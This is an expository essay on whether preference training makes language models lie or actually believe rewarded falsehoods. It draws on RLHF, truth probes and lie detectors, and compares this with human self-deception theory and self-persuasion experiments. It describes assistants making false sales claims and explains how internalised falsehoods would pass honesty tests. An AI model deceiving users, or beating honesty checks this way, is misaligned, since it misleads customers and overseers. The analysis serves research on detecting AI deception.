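# Whether training changes what a language model believes or only what it says, compared with human self-deception

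## Belief, assertion and the gap between them in language models

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a large amount of text, then train it again to give answers people like. This second stage can lead a model to make false statements. It is less clear whether it also changes what the model treats as true, and the answer affects how anyone could detect the false statements.

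Suppose that a shopping assistant built on such a model tells a customer that a phone supports 5G, and the phone does not. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested assistants in a simulated shop of this kind. Each product had eight attributes, some of them yes-or-no features such as 5G support. The assistant had all or part of the attribute table, while the customer could see only the price. Four different internal states could lie behind the assistant's sentence:

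1. The model represents the claim as false and states it anyway. This is a lie.
2. The model's statement does not depend on what it represents. It would have produced the same sentence about any phone. This is indifference to truth, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit.
3. The model represents the claim as true because its data were wrong. Perhaps the product table contained a mistake. This is an honest error.
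4. The model represents the claim as true because training rewarded it for saying so.

The customer reads the same words whether the model is lying, indifferent to the truth, honestly mistaken or stating a belief that training produced. Researchers can in principle tell lies from indifference by measuring how far a model's claims depend on its beliefs, as Liang and colleagues' Bullshit Index does. An honest error and a belief that training produced are harder to separate, because in both cases the model treats the claim as true when it speaks. They differ only in their history, so an experimenter has to compare the model before and after the training, or two copies that received different rewards.

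Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the answer the speaker considers most probable. A lie about the phone is neither truthful nor honest. If the assistant has come to treat the false claim as true, its answer is honest by this definition, but it is still false and the customer still buys the wrong phone.

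### How preference training works

Preference training is any training that makes a model's outputs score higher with human raters or with a model of their judgments. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train the text-predicting model on example dialogues, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing them. They then collect people's choices between answers to the same prompt and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, the language model generates many answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring text more likely.

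The reward model usually rests on one equation, given in this form in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025). For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, the probability that a person prefers the first answer is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. If raters choose "yes, it supports 5G" over "no, it does not" 88 percent of the time, a reward model that fits their choices scores the first answer about 2 points higher than the second.

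The reward function r depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on the internal state that produced the answer. A lie and a sincere mistake in the same words therefore receive the same reward. Direct preference optimization, a common alternative that has no separate reward model, learns from the same pairs of texts, so it also treats the two alike.

Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem about training with evaluators whose mistakes a model can learn to predict, for instance because customers reliably reward good news they cannot check. Every model that answers optimally under those training conditions gives the answer the evaluator would judge true, even when the model considers another answer more probable. Random mistakes are less harmful, since honest answering may still be the best policy. The theorem concerns an ideal agent whose beliefs about the world stay accurate, so its false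 answers are lies. Real training adjusts both the weights that store facts and the weights that turn facts into answers, and the reward is the same whichever of them change.

The superficial alignment hypothesis gives some reason to expect a model's factual knowledge to survive later training. According to the hypothesis, models learn nearly everything they know in the initial training, and the later stages teach format and style. One of Lambert's examples fits this well. The base model Llama 3.1 405B, given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", continued with George W. Bush and then produced unrelated web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other later training, gave the same name in a tidy two-sentence answer. If all preference training worked like this, it would produce lies or indifference to the truth without changing beliefs. But Lambert rejects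 the hypothesis as a general account, partly because later training now does much more than adjust style and uses a growing share of the computing.

### Measuring what a model treats as true

"Belief" here is shorthand for what a model treats as true, as far as certain measurements can show. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses the word in the same way. An assertion is what the model states to the user as true, and the belief–assertion gap is a measured difference between the two. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) applies to neural networks the distinction between standing beliefs and beliefs active at a given moment. Standing beliefs would sit in a network's weights, and active beliefs would sit in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Preference training changes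 the weights, while a user's message changes only the activations.

The simplest way to measure a model's belief is to ask it in a neutral setting, where nothing favours a false answer, and see whether it answers consistently. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a behavioural definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes a claim if it consistently outputs that claim, or text that agrees with it, when asked directly. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a "default belief" as what the ordinary assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and checks it by sampling five answers to each question. The study then discards every question the assistant answers incorrectly. This filter makes sense for testing whether lie detectors can recover knowledge, but it also removes every false belief, including any that training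 might have produced.

A more demanding test is whether one belief can explain many different answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They asked each model 16 questions about every case, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. They assumed that a single number between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, underlay all 16 answers, and that a higher number always made a "yes" decision more likely. For the most capable models, a number inferred from some of the answers ranked the remaining ones correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons. In the best models, the answer to a single direct request for a probability achieved over 90 percent of that predictive success. Weaker models were much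 less coherent.

Exact coherence is too strict a requirement. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' probabilities rarely satisfy the formal requirements exactly but usually need only modest adjustment to do so. A worse problem for the present question is that a model trained to please may still give pleasing answers in a setting meant to be neutral. If the shopping assistant has learned to answer "yes" to any question about a phone's features, its answers will be consistent and will look like belief.

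A second measurement uses answer probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so a researcher can pose a multiple-choice question and read off the probability of each option before the model answers. Liang and colleagues measure belief this way, using the probability of the first token of the reply. This method can detect shifts too small to change the chosen answer, such as a fall in its probability from 95 to 60 percent. However, it still measures the model's answering behaviour, so training that changes how a model answers can change these probabilities too.

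The third looks for effects on other reasoning. If the assistant treats the phone as supporting 5G, it should also recommend the phone to someone whose only network is 5G, even if the question never mentions the feature. Sturgeon and colleagues use two such tests. In one, they place a claim in the model's own reply, object with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and record whether the model defends it. In the other, they ask a question whose answer depends on the claim and check whether the model reasons from it. These tests help measure belief depth, which is how far a claim is used in related reasoning, survives challenge and is represented internally like genuine knowledge. A model that had only memorised a sales line would probably do badly on the second test but might do well on the first, because a model can learn to defend a claim without treating it as true.

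### Truth probes

The fourth measurement bypasses the model's answers. A truth probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. The language model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each of which computes 4,096 numbers for every token of the text. To build a probe, a researcher collects statements whose truth is not in doubt, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and labels each one true or false. The researcher passes the statements through the model, records the numbers at the last token in one layer, and fits a classifier to them. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write it as

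p = σ(w · h)

where h is the list of activations with the average subtracted, w is a list of fitted weights, and p is the score, between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far along it a statement lies. Sturgeon and colleagues fit theirs to 800 true and 800 false statements. To test the sentence about the phone, one passes it through the same model and computes p.

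*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way a program that predicts text can come to have such a direction. In the paper's training text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false statements near other false ones, so separating the two helps to predict what comes next. A very small model trained on this text first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false statements along a line.

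A probe can score highly on a test set without measuring belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the labels have to come from settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth. A true statement may also be widely believed and easy to verify online. In their earlier work, probe accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent when they added negated sentences ("Paris is not the capital of France"). *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that such failures depend more on the language model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues found that performance also depended on the layer. Their probe, trained on plain statements about cities, was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but up to layer 10 it ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. In the middle layers it handled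 both.

Probes pick up more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with classifiers given only the words. Both were trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, then tested on statements about Spanish–English translation. The word-only classifiers scored 0.49, about chance, and the probes scored 0.97.

That result rules out the crudest explanation but not subtler ones. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, instead of belief. This is a serious worry for preference training, because rewarding a model for a convenient claim (one that benefits the speaker if the audience accepts it) makes that claim more likely as text. A probe sensitive to likelihood could therefore show a rise even if the model still treated the claim as false. Training can also rotate the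 truth direction, making a probe fitted beforehand inaccurate on the changed model, so Sturgeon and colleagues refit their probes after training.

A model can also contain information that it does not use. Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief-like representation to be accurate on suitable facts, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. Researchers can test for use by altering the activations along the supposed truth direction and checking whether the answers change accordingly.

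Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, shows that language models can represent information without using it well in their answers. In six base models and their post-trained versions, probes recovered the truth of negated statements almost perfectly. Several of the base models still answered poorly about those statements, and later training fixed this. On a different task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, later training on average made the answers worse, although probes still separated the texts well. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the decline came from training on example dialogues, not from preference training. Nobody had rewarded these models for misreporting authorship. A gap between belief and assertion can therefore come from a failure to read out what the model represents, so calling it a lie requires further evidence.

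The measurements can also diverge within a single conversation. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tracked four signals while a user repeated a question, agreed with the answer or disputed it. In the small model Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy did not. The likelihood of the answer's wording often rose. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer being true hardly changed, but it collapsed when the user talked the model out of a correct answer. A probe fitted to the first answers rose both when the model switched to the right answer and when it kept a wrong one, so it seemed to track persistence more than truth. The probe result did not hold up on new questions in four of the other models.

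Tran concludes that the signals cannot all be estimates of one underlying confidence. This is in tension with Smolin and Wilder's success using a single number, but their best results came from much more capable models answering separate questions, with no user arguing back. At least for weaker models under pressure, one measurement is not enough. Evidence that training has changed a belief is strong when several measurements change together, especially when one of them is very different from the kind of answer that was rewarded.

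### Whether models have beliefs at all

Some philosophers and computer scientists deny that anything in a language model should be called a belief. One argument is that a model only predicts sequences of words, so it cannot really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth in many matters because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth may likewise help a model predict text.

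In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) question whether a model trained only to predict text has beliefs at all. A belief is defective if it is false, but an act of imagination is not. The model's internal states seem more like imagination, because their function is to predict text, and a false picture of the world that predicted text well would fulfil that function perfectly. They answer that later training can reward truthfulness, which would make truth the standard for these states and so make them beliefs. This answer is weakest in the case at issue here. If customers reward the claim that the phone supports 5G, training makes approval the standard, and on Hofweber and colleagues' own account it is doubtful that the resulting state would be a belief.

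We can study whether training changes a model's beliefs without first settling whether models have beliefs at all. Chalmers suggests speaking of "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat could have when it represents the temperature. Attributing such attitudes to a system doesn't imply that it has a mind. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. That sceptic can read "belief" as "the state that these four measurements pick out". It is still an empirical question whether that state changes when raters reward a false claim, and whether a test for lying would detect it.

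### When the gap closes

A test for lying needs something to compare the assertion with. Suppose the phone does not support 5G, and before preference training the assistant, asked neutrally, gives a probability of 5 percent that it does. After some training, the assistant still gives 5 percent when asked neutrally but tells customers "yes". A test that compares the two answers will detect this wide gap. With further training, the neutral answer might move to 95 percent, the assistant might begin to reason from the claim in other conversations, and the probe score might rise as well. The test would then classify the assistant as honest, even though its claim is still false.

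The same result on an honesty test could mean that training stopped the model from lying or that it made the model believe the lie. Only checking the model's answers against the facts, or comparing them with its answers before training, would distinguish the two. A theory from evolutionary biology holds that people similarly come to believe convenient falsehoods because falsehoods are harder to detect when the speaker believes them.

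## The theory that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others

Surveys suggest that many people overrate themselves. Among one million high school seniors, 70 percent rated themselves above average in leadership ability and only 2 percent below average. A quarter put themselves in the top 1 percent for getting along with others. In a survey of university professors, 94 percent thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. The philosopher Mele (1997) cites these figures in *Real self-deception* as a sign that wanting something to be true can lead people to believe it. It is puzzling that natural selection would produce accurate senses, which help an animal find food and notice danger, and then a mind that distorts the information they gather.

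The biologist Robert Trivers suggested this theory in 1976, in a foreword to Richard Dawkins's book *The Selfish Gene*. If animals often gain by deceiving one another, selection will favour animals that can spot deception. That should in turn favour some self-deception, "rendering some facts and motives unconscious so as not to betray" the deceit. The psychologist Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, writes that Trivers's sentence may contain more insight per word than any other in the social sciences. Trivers developed the idea in a 1985 book. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) stated it most fully in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, which a journal published with critical commentaries, including Pinker's, and a reply.

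### Why believing a falsehood might beat lying

A man selling a used car whose engine burns oil can get a better price by convincing the buyer that the engine is sound. But buyers who can recognise a liar keep their money. Over many generations, people should therefore become better at recognising liars, and selection should favour liars who hide the signs that they are lying.

Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves* quotes Trivers listing three such signs. Liars are nervous because they fear the consequences of being caught. They try to control their nervousness, which can make them seem rehearsed. Lying also takes mental effort, since the liar has to suppress the truth, invent something plausible and tell it convincingly. In 1985 Trivers gave the examples of "shifty eyes, sweaty palms, and croaky voices". A seller who believes the engine is sound has no reason to show any of these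 signs.

Von Hippel and Trivers add two benefits. Self-deception removes the mental effort of lying, which helps even if nobody is watching for signs of strain. It can also reduce the punishment if the deception is discovered, because people tend to forgive a mistake more readily than a lie. Even without a particular lie to tell, people who overrate themselves can show more confidence than the facts warrant, which brings social advantages.

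A simple comparison shows how these benefits combine. Suppose the seller gains g if the sale goes through. The buyer catches a conscious liar with probability p and a self-deceived seller with probability q, and imposes a penalty of c on the liar and c′ on the self-deceived seller. Lying costs m in mental effort. Believing the falsehood costs e, because the seller will also act on it himself, perhaps by driving his family across the country in the car before it sells. Self-deception then pays better than lying if

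(p − q)g + (pc − qc′) + m > e

Suppose the gain is £1,000, the chance of being caught is 30 percent if the seller knows he is lying and 20 percent if he believes his own story, the penalties in those two cases are £500 and £300, and the effort is worth £10. The left side is then £100 + £90 + £10, or £200, so the seller does better to believe his story if the false belief costs him less than £200. Most disputes about the theory concern the size of one of these quantities.

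### How a mind could mislead itself

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), at a minimum, some motive or emotion seems to lead a self-deceived person to acquire and keep a false belief despite evidence against it. The person may also behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. Philosophers disagree about nearly everything beyond this.

Some of the disagreement comes from treating self-deception like one person deceiving another. An ordinary deceiver knows a truth that the victim does not. Someone who plays both parts must believe and disbelieve the same claim at once, which seems impossible. Mele calls this the static puzzle. A second puzzle, the dynamic one, is how anyone could carry out a plan to fool themselves while knowing the plan.

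Von Hippel and Trivers answer that the mind is divided. Conscious memories and attitudes can differ from unconscious ones, and automatic processes can run separately from controlled ones. A memory of topping up the oil every week might influence some of the car seller's behaviour without ever coming to mind while he talks to a buyer.

A person can also arrive at a convenient belief without any such division of the mind, by searching for evidence or interpreting it in a biased way. The seller may avoid taking the car to a mechanic, and if he sees blue smoke from the exhaust, he may put it down to cold weather. In one of Mele's examples, Sid is fond of his classmate Roz. When she refuses to go out with him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, he decides that she is playing hard to get and counts her refusal as evidence that she loves him.

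Memory can introduce bias too. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, gives the example of people who want to believe they will succeed academically. They may recall more of their past successes than their failures, which can bias their conclusion even if each memory is accurate. They may also invent theories about why their personality suits them to study.

### Motivated reasoning and its limit

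Motivated reasoning is reasoning towards a conclusion the person already wants. Kunda distinguishes wanting to reach an accurate conclusion from wanting to reach a particular one. Either goal affects which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person uses. People who want to be accurate choose the methods they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion choose those most likely to produce it.

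The desire for accuracy changes how people think. In a simulated murder trial, people who expected to have to justify their verdict gave less undue weight to the evidence they saw first. In experiments of this kind, telling people they would have to justify their judgment helped only if they were told before they saw the evidence. Telling them after the evidence but before they gave their judgment made no difference. This suggests that the desire for accuracy affected how they took in the evidence, not just how they reported their conclusion.

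Psychologists in the 1970s objected that people might reach self-serving conclusions simply because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible, without any wish being involved. An experiment that Kunda published in 1987, described by Mele, is hard to explain that way. Seventy-five women and 86 men read an article that warned women to avoid caffeine because it caused a breast disease linked in its advanced stages to cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were significantly less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, the difference was much smaller and slightly in the opposite direction. If heavy consumers doubted the article merely because they knew more about coffee, the men among them should have doubted it too. When the reported danger was modest, women who consumed a lot of caffeine were as convinced as the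 others.

People cannot believe whatever they like. In Kunda's account, they try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. When the arguments against it are strong, they often have to give it up. They keep what earlier researchers called an "illusion of objectivity" because they do not notice that they have consulted only part of what they know. If they had wanted the opposite conclusion, they might have been able to justify that instead.

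Kunda's account does not depend on evolution or on deceiving anyone, but it fits Trivers's theory well, because a justification that would satisfy a dispassionate observer is also what a seller needs to persuade a buyer. The need for such a justification limits self-deception, which should therefore be most common where the evidence is mixed or hard to check. For example, a seller can more easily persuade himself that a car's engine will last for years than that a red car is blue.

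### Deceiving oneself without meaning to

Mele argues that both puzzles rest on a mistake, because ordinary self-deception does not have the structure of a lie. He gives four conditions that are together enough for a person to be self-deceived in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats relevant evidence, or what seems to be relevant evidence, in a way biased by motivation.
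3. This biased treatment causes the belief in the normal way, and not through some freak chain of events.
4. The evidence the person has supports the opposite belief better.

None of these conditions requires the person to have known the truth beforehand or to have intended any deception. Mele does not consider the fourth strictly necessary, because someone may have gathered evidence so selectively that the evidence they have favours the false belief.

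A desire can bias thinking without any plan, because it works through habits of mind that cause errors even when people don't want a particular answer. For example, people notice and remember vivid information more than dull information, and they look for evidence that supports an idea more often than evidence against it. A desire can make welcome evidence more vivid and determine which idea people test. People can also deceive themselves through deliberate acts without intending to. Mele imagines a girl, Beth, whose father has died. For comfort, she chooses to look at photographs of the two of them playing and turns away from memories of him leaving her behind to play ball with her brothers. She comes to believe, falsely, that she was the person he loved most.

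People can also deceive themselves on purpose, but the clear cases look unlike typical self-deception. In Mele's example, a forgetful prankster called Ike writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class that day, knowing this is false and expecting to forget. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it.

The philosopher Donald Davidson held that self-deceivers must be aware that the evidence is against them, since otherwise they would have no reason to distort it. Mele replies that evidence can be threatening even to someone who has not concluded that it outweighs the evidence on the other side. A woman's thoughts may drift away from the possibility that her husband is having an affair because it is unpleasant, without her first deciding that he probably is. This makes self-deception much less mysterious, but it also means that the truth may never have been in the person's mind.

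### Truth hidden and truth never acquired

Two car sellers might tell a buyer, with equal sincerity, that the engine is sound. One heard a mechanic diagnose a fault last month and has since pushed it out of mind, though the diagnosis may still be stored somewhere in his memory. The other has never let a mechanic look, so he has no diagnosis to hide.

A test of hidden knowledge should give different results in these cases. If a person retains the truth, a suitable test might find traces of it in involuntary reactions, in unguarded choices, or in what the person remembers once they have nothing left to gain from the deception. No such test can find the truth in a person who never acquired it. An investigator would then have to check the claim against the facts or study how the belief arose, as with a language model if training has changed what it believes.

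The psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim thought they had found people who held a true belief without being aware of it. They defined self-deception as holding two contradictory beliefs at once, while being unaware of one of them because of some motive. In their experiments, people listened to recordings of voices, including their own. Some said that their own voice was someone else's, yet showed bodily reactions that go with recognising it, such as changes in the skin's electrical conductance. Mele doubts that a skin reaction shows belief. The body may respond to a familiar voice before the person has formed any belief about whose it is, and another team found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances.

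George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked people to keep a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear. They then told some that greater tolerance indicated a healthy heart, and others that lower tolerance did. On a second attempt, people tended to shift in the direction they had been told was healthy, and most denied having tried to. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many believed they had not tried while also believing, unconsciously, that they had. Mele accepts that these people were motivated and that many of the denials were sincere, but he sees no need to assume the unconscious belief. He thinks that wanting a good result and knowing what would count as one is enough to explain what they did, because people can act on a motive without recognising it, even unconsciously.

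These experiments therefore neither show nor rule out that self-deceivers still hold the true belief. Mele accepts that some people may hold contradictory beliefs, and argues only that the evidence can be explained without assuming that they do.

It is not obvious whether evolution would favour self-deceivers who keep a hidden true belief or those who never learn the truth. In 1985 Trivers adopted Gur and Sackeim's definition, which requires the hidden belief. Mele points out that this weakens Trivers's own argument. If an unconscious belief can change the skin's conductance, it might also produce the sweaty palms that give a liar away. A speaker who never learned the truth would be safer. Pinker sees an advantage in keeping the hidden belief, because an accurate record somewhere in the mind keeps the person from losing touch with reality. In the earlier comparison, a hidden true belief lowers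 e, the cost of acting on a false belief, but may raise q, the chance that the buyer detects something wrong. The balance could differ from one subject to another, so there is no strong reason to expect all self-deception to take the same form.

### Whether a motivated bias is self-deception

Pinker argues that the concept of self-deception is useful only if a system contains both an accurate representation and a systematically inaccurate one, and the part with the accurate version controls what information reaches the other part. By this standard, an inaccurate thermostat does not deceive itself. Pinker applies the same test to an experiment by Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch on people's inflated images of their own appearance. He asks whether there is any evidence that the brain registers a more accurate image anywhere. If not, the result is a bias, and the theory of self-deception adds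 nothing to the explanation.

Mele had already answered a similar demand by comparing self-deception with addiction. Many people think of addiction as a disease. If it turned out not to be one, we would conclude that we had misunderstood what was wrong with addicts, not that there were no addicts. Likewise, if people who ignore the signs of a spouse's affair turn out to have only one belief on the matter, they are still the people we invented the word "self-deception" to describe. In *Reflections on self-deception*, their reply to the commentaries, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) consider ten questions that the critics raised, including whether self-deception needs two representations. They conclude that none of the ten forces a major change in their theory.

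Mele has the stronger argument about what "self-deceived" means, because his usage fits the ordinary cases. But Pinker's distinction is more useful for designing a test, since calling both sellers self-deceived does not make the missing diagnosis easier to find.

### How well people detect lies

The theory assumes that lying is risky because audiences are good at noticing it. In experiments, however, people watching strangers usually do little better than chance at telling lies from truths. If buyers cannot tell a lying seller from a sincere one, p and q are nearly equal, and the largest benefit in the example above disappears.

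Trivers's account of the cues partly answers this objection. People who meet anonymously or only rarely cannot compare a speaker's behaviour with how that person normally behaves, so they have to rely on general signs of lying. Someone who has known the seller for years may notice that he is talking faster than usual. Experiments with strangers leave out this knowledge, and often also serious penalties and the chance to ask questions. They may therefore underestimate how risky lying was for our ancestors, who spent much of their lives among people they knew.

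This defence is reasonable, but it needs support from studies of friends, relatives and colleagues with something to lose. Otherwise the theory is too easy to protect, because its defenders could take good lie detection as evidence that liars need self-deception and poor lie detection as evidence that self-deception has worked. The other two benefits depend less on how well people detect lies. Lying can be tiring even when nobody notices the strain, and a buyer who discovers the fault a month later may still care whether the seller knew about it.

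### Whether overconfidence lasts

According to an article in Scientific American, the psychologist Cameron Anderson showed in 2012 that overconfident people seem more competent to others and have higher social status. Anderson thinks there is a good chance that self-deception evolved to help people deceive others.

The advantage may not last, because audiences can also learn from results. A surgeon who overrates her skill may win patients at first, then lose them when operations go wrong. She will also accept cases she should have refused, because she does not know which ones are too hard for her. A surgeon who knew she was boasting could refuse the hardest ones. In the comparison above, e grows with every decision that depends on the false belief, while the gain from a good first impression may come only once.

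Von Hippel and Trivers accept that self-deception has disadvantages. Their theory requires only that the benefits were greater on average in the situations where the tendency evolved. Mele suggests how a person might avoid the worst of the disadvantages. He describes a scholar called Don, who convinces himself that a journal was wrong to reject his article. Earlier, Don had wanted just as much to believe that the article was ready to submit, but he kept looking for faults in it. Mele suggests that Don may have strongly wanted to avoid submitting an unfinished paper and cared much less about misjudging the referees afterwards. If fear of particular mistakes can block the bias in this way, self-deception should be strongest where mistakes have the least serious consequences for the person making them, which would make the surgeon's overconfidence harder to explain than the seller's.

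### Whether self-deception needs an audience

People may also deceive themselves for reasons unrelated to persuading others. A flattering belief feels good, and optimism may encourage people to attempt difficult things. If these benefits are enough to explain self-deception, there is no need to suppose, as Trivers does, that it serves to deceive others.

Pinker argues that these private benefits cannot explain why evolution would distort belief. Suppose you check a thermometer every morning and dress too warmly. You could adjust the thermometer to read too high, but it would be better to change your rule about when to put on a sweater. Altering the thermometer can also spoil other decisions that depend on it. For example, if it reads 35°F when the temperature is 30°F, you will leave your potted plants outside to freeze.

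The same holds for motivation. Suppose a venture has a 35 percent chance of success and is worth attempting, but a person attempts only ventures that seem to have more than a 50 percent chance. Evolution could make the person believe the chance is 70 percent, or it could leave the belief accurate and lower the threshold to 30 percent. The person attempts the venture either way, but only the false belief can spoil other decisions.

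An audience matters because it responds to signs of belief as well as to actions. If the seller had a lower threshold for lying, he would lie more often, but his voice would be no steadier. Pinker therefore finds it convincing that evolution would distort belief because of the contest between deceivers and their audiences, but not for the sake of happiness or motivation. His argument assumes that selection could have changed the decision rule as easily as the belief. He anticipates the reply that brains may not be so well designed, and objects that without a standard of good design, one could explain any fact about people by saying that it had to be so.

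McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011), in *Protesting too much*, propose that the audience for self-deception is the speaker. People learn what they are like partly from their own words and actions, so someone may insist that a marriage is happy as a signal to themselves. McKay and colleagues think this explains the ritual quality of some self-deceptive statements, and the gap that often remains between what self-deceivers say and what they believe. They also criticise von Hippel and Trivers for ignoring the moral discomfort of deceiving people. On their account, someone can repeat a statement with apparent feeling while the underlying belief stays much the same, whereas Trivers's theory needs the belief, or at least its conscious part, to change.

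The cognitive scientist Harnad (2011), in *Deceiving ourselves about self-deception*, objects that if humans were merely machines for surviving and reproducing, the problem of self-deception would not exist, because an unconscious robot would have no reason to misinform itself. Trivers's argument does offer a reason, since a robot whose stored record of the truth audibly altered its voice would deceive others better without that record. But von Hippel and Trivers rely on moving the truth from the conscious mind to the unconscious, and Harnad's objection shows that they still need to explain why a conscious record would affect the voice more than an unconscious one.

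Experiments can also help distinguish the theory that self-deception exists to persuade others from theories that involve no outside audience. If it exists to persuade others, people should become more convinced of a convenient claim when they have to persuade someone of it than when they merely wish it were true.

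## Experiments on whether wanting to persuade changes private belief

The theory of self-deception predicts that people who want to persuade others come to believe the persuasive things they say, not just say them. Checking this prediction requires a measure of belief that people have no reason to inflate. If someone will soon have to boast about a test result and a researcher asks how the test went, the answer could be a sincere estimate or a rehearsal of the boast.

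Early experiments lacked such a measure. In 1959 the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, people who received $1 later rated the task 1.8 points more interesting than people who received nothing, according to the survey in *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021). People who received $20 rated it only 0.4 points more interesting. But nobody earned anything for an accurate rating, so people who had praised the task could have rated it highly just to seem consistent.

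### Paying for accurate private estimates

Economists deal with this problem by paying people for accurate estimates that no other participant will see. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave people an intelligence test in groups of four and asked each person how likely they were to be among the top two in the group. They used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which works like this:

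1. The participant considers two ways to win €3. One is a bet that pays if they are in the top two. The other is a lottery with a known chance of winning. They state the chance, say 60 percent, at which they would find the two equally attractive.
2. A computer draws a percentage at random.
3. If the computer's number is higher than the participant's, the participant plays a lottery with the computer's chance of winning. If it is lower, the participant gets the bet on their own result.

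Honesty gives the best chance of winning. Suppose a woman thinks her chance is 60 percent but says 80. If the computer draws 70, she gets the bet on her result instead of a 70 percent lottery, which she would have preferred. If she says 40 and the computer draws 50, she gets a 50 percent lottery when she would rather have bet on her result.

The procedure penalizes large exaggerations much more than small ones. If every percentage is equally likely to come up, overstating by 4 points lowers the chance of winning by only 0.08 percentage points, or about a quarter of a cent in expected payment. Payment alone would therefore hardly discourage a slight exaggeration. But the instructions also stressed that no other participant would ever see the estimates, so an exaggeration could not impress the people the participant hoped to persuade.

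### The interview experiment

In Schwardmann and van der Weele's main experiment, 288 participants in Munich spent ten minutes on 15 visual puzzles. The researchers then told half of them, the contestants, that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers" in short face-to-face meetings that they had done well. The other half, the control group, did not yet know about the meetings. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two.

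Two people in every group of four finish in the top two, so accurate estimates would average 50 percent. The control group, who expected no interview, averaged 57.8 percent, about 8 points too high. The contestants, who expected one, averaged 62.0 percent, about 4 points higher than the control group. Trivers's theory might also explain the control group's overconfidence, if people bring to the laboratory a habit they formed by persuading others in daily life, but the experiment is evidence only about the 4 points added by expecting an interview.

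This first result is fragile. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to 8.4 points, and the difference is no longer statistically significant without one member of the control group, who gave an estimate of 5 percent. Schwardmann and van der Weele note that this participant was not in the top two, and that their theory predicts fewer such realistic estimates among people who stand to gain from confidence. That is a fair reason to keep the data point, but the experiment needs to be repeated because the result's significance depends on one of 288 participants.

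They repeated the experiment with 400 new participants. Those who expected to persuade someone averaged 60.8 percent and the others 54.4 percent, a 6.4-point gap that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.006). This second experiment is the main evidence for the effect. In it, they also tested for other motives, such as wanting to feel less guilty about lying, to enjoy the thought of success or to appear consistent to the experimenter, and found no evidence for any of them.

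### Whether belief makes people more persuasive

The theory also holds only if confidence helps people persuade others. Confident people may do well in interviews because they are charming or able, so Schwardmann and van der Weele varied confidence at random. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a ball that a computer had drawn from a virtual urn. The urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones for contestants in the top two, and 5 black and 15 red for the rest. The contestants knew these numbers, so a black ball was evidence of being in the top two, but on average a quarter of the draws would be misleading. Someone who had put their chance at 60 percent should have raised it to about 82 percent after seeing a black ball and lowered it to about 33 percent after a red one. Two people with equally good results could therefore enter the interviews with very different confidence because of luck.

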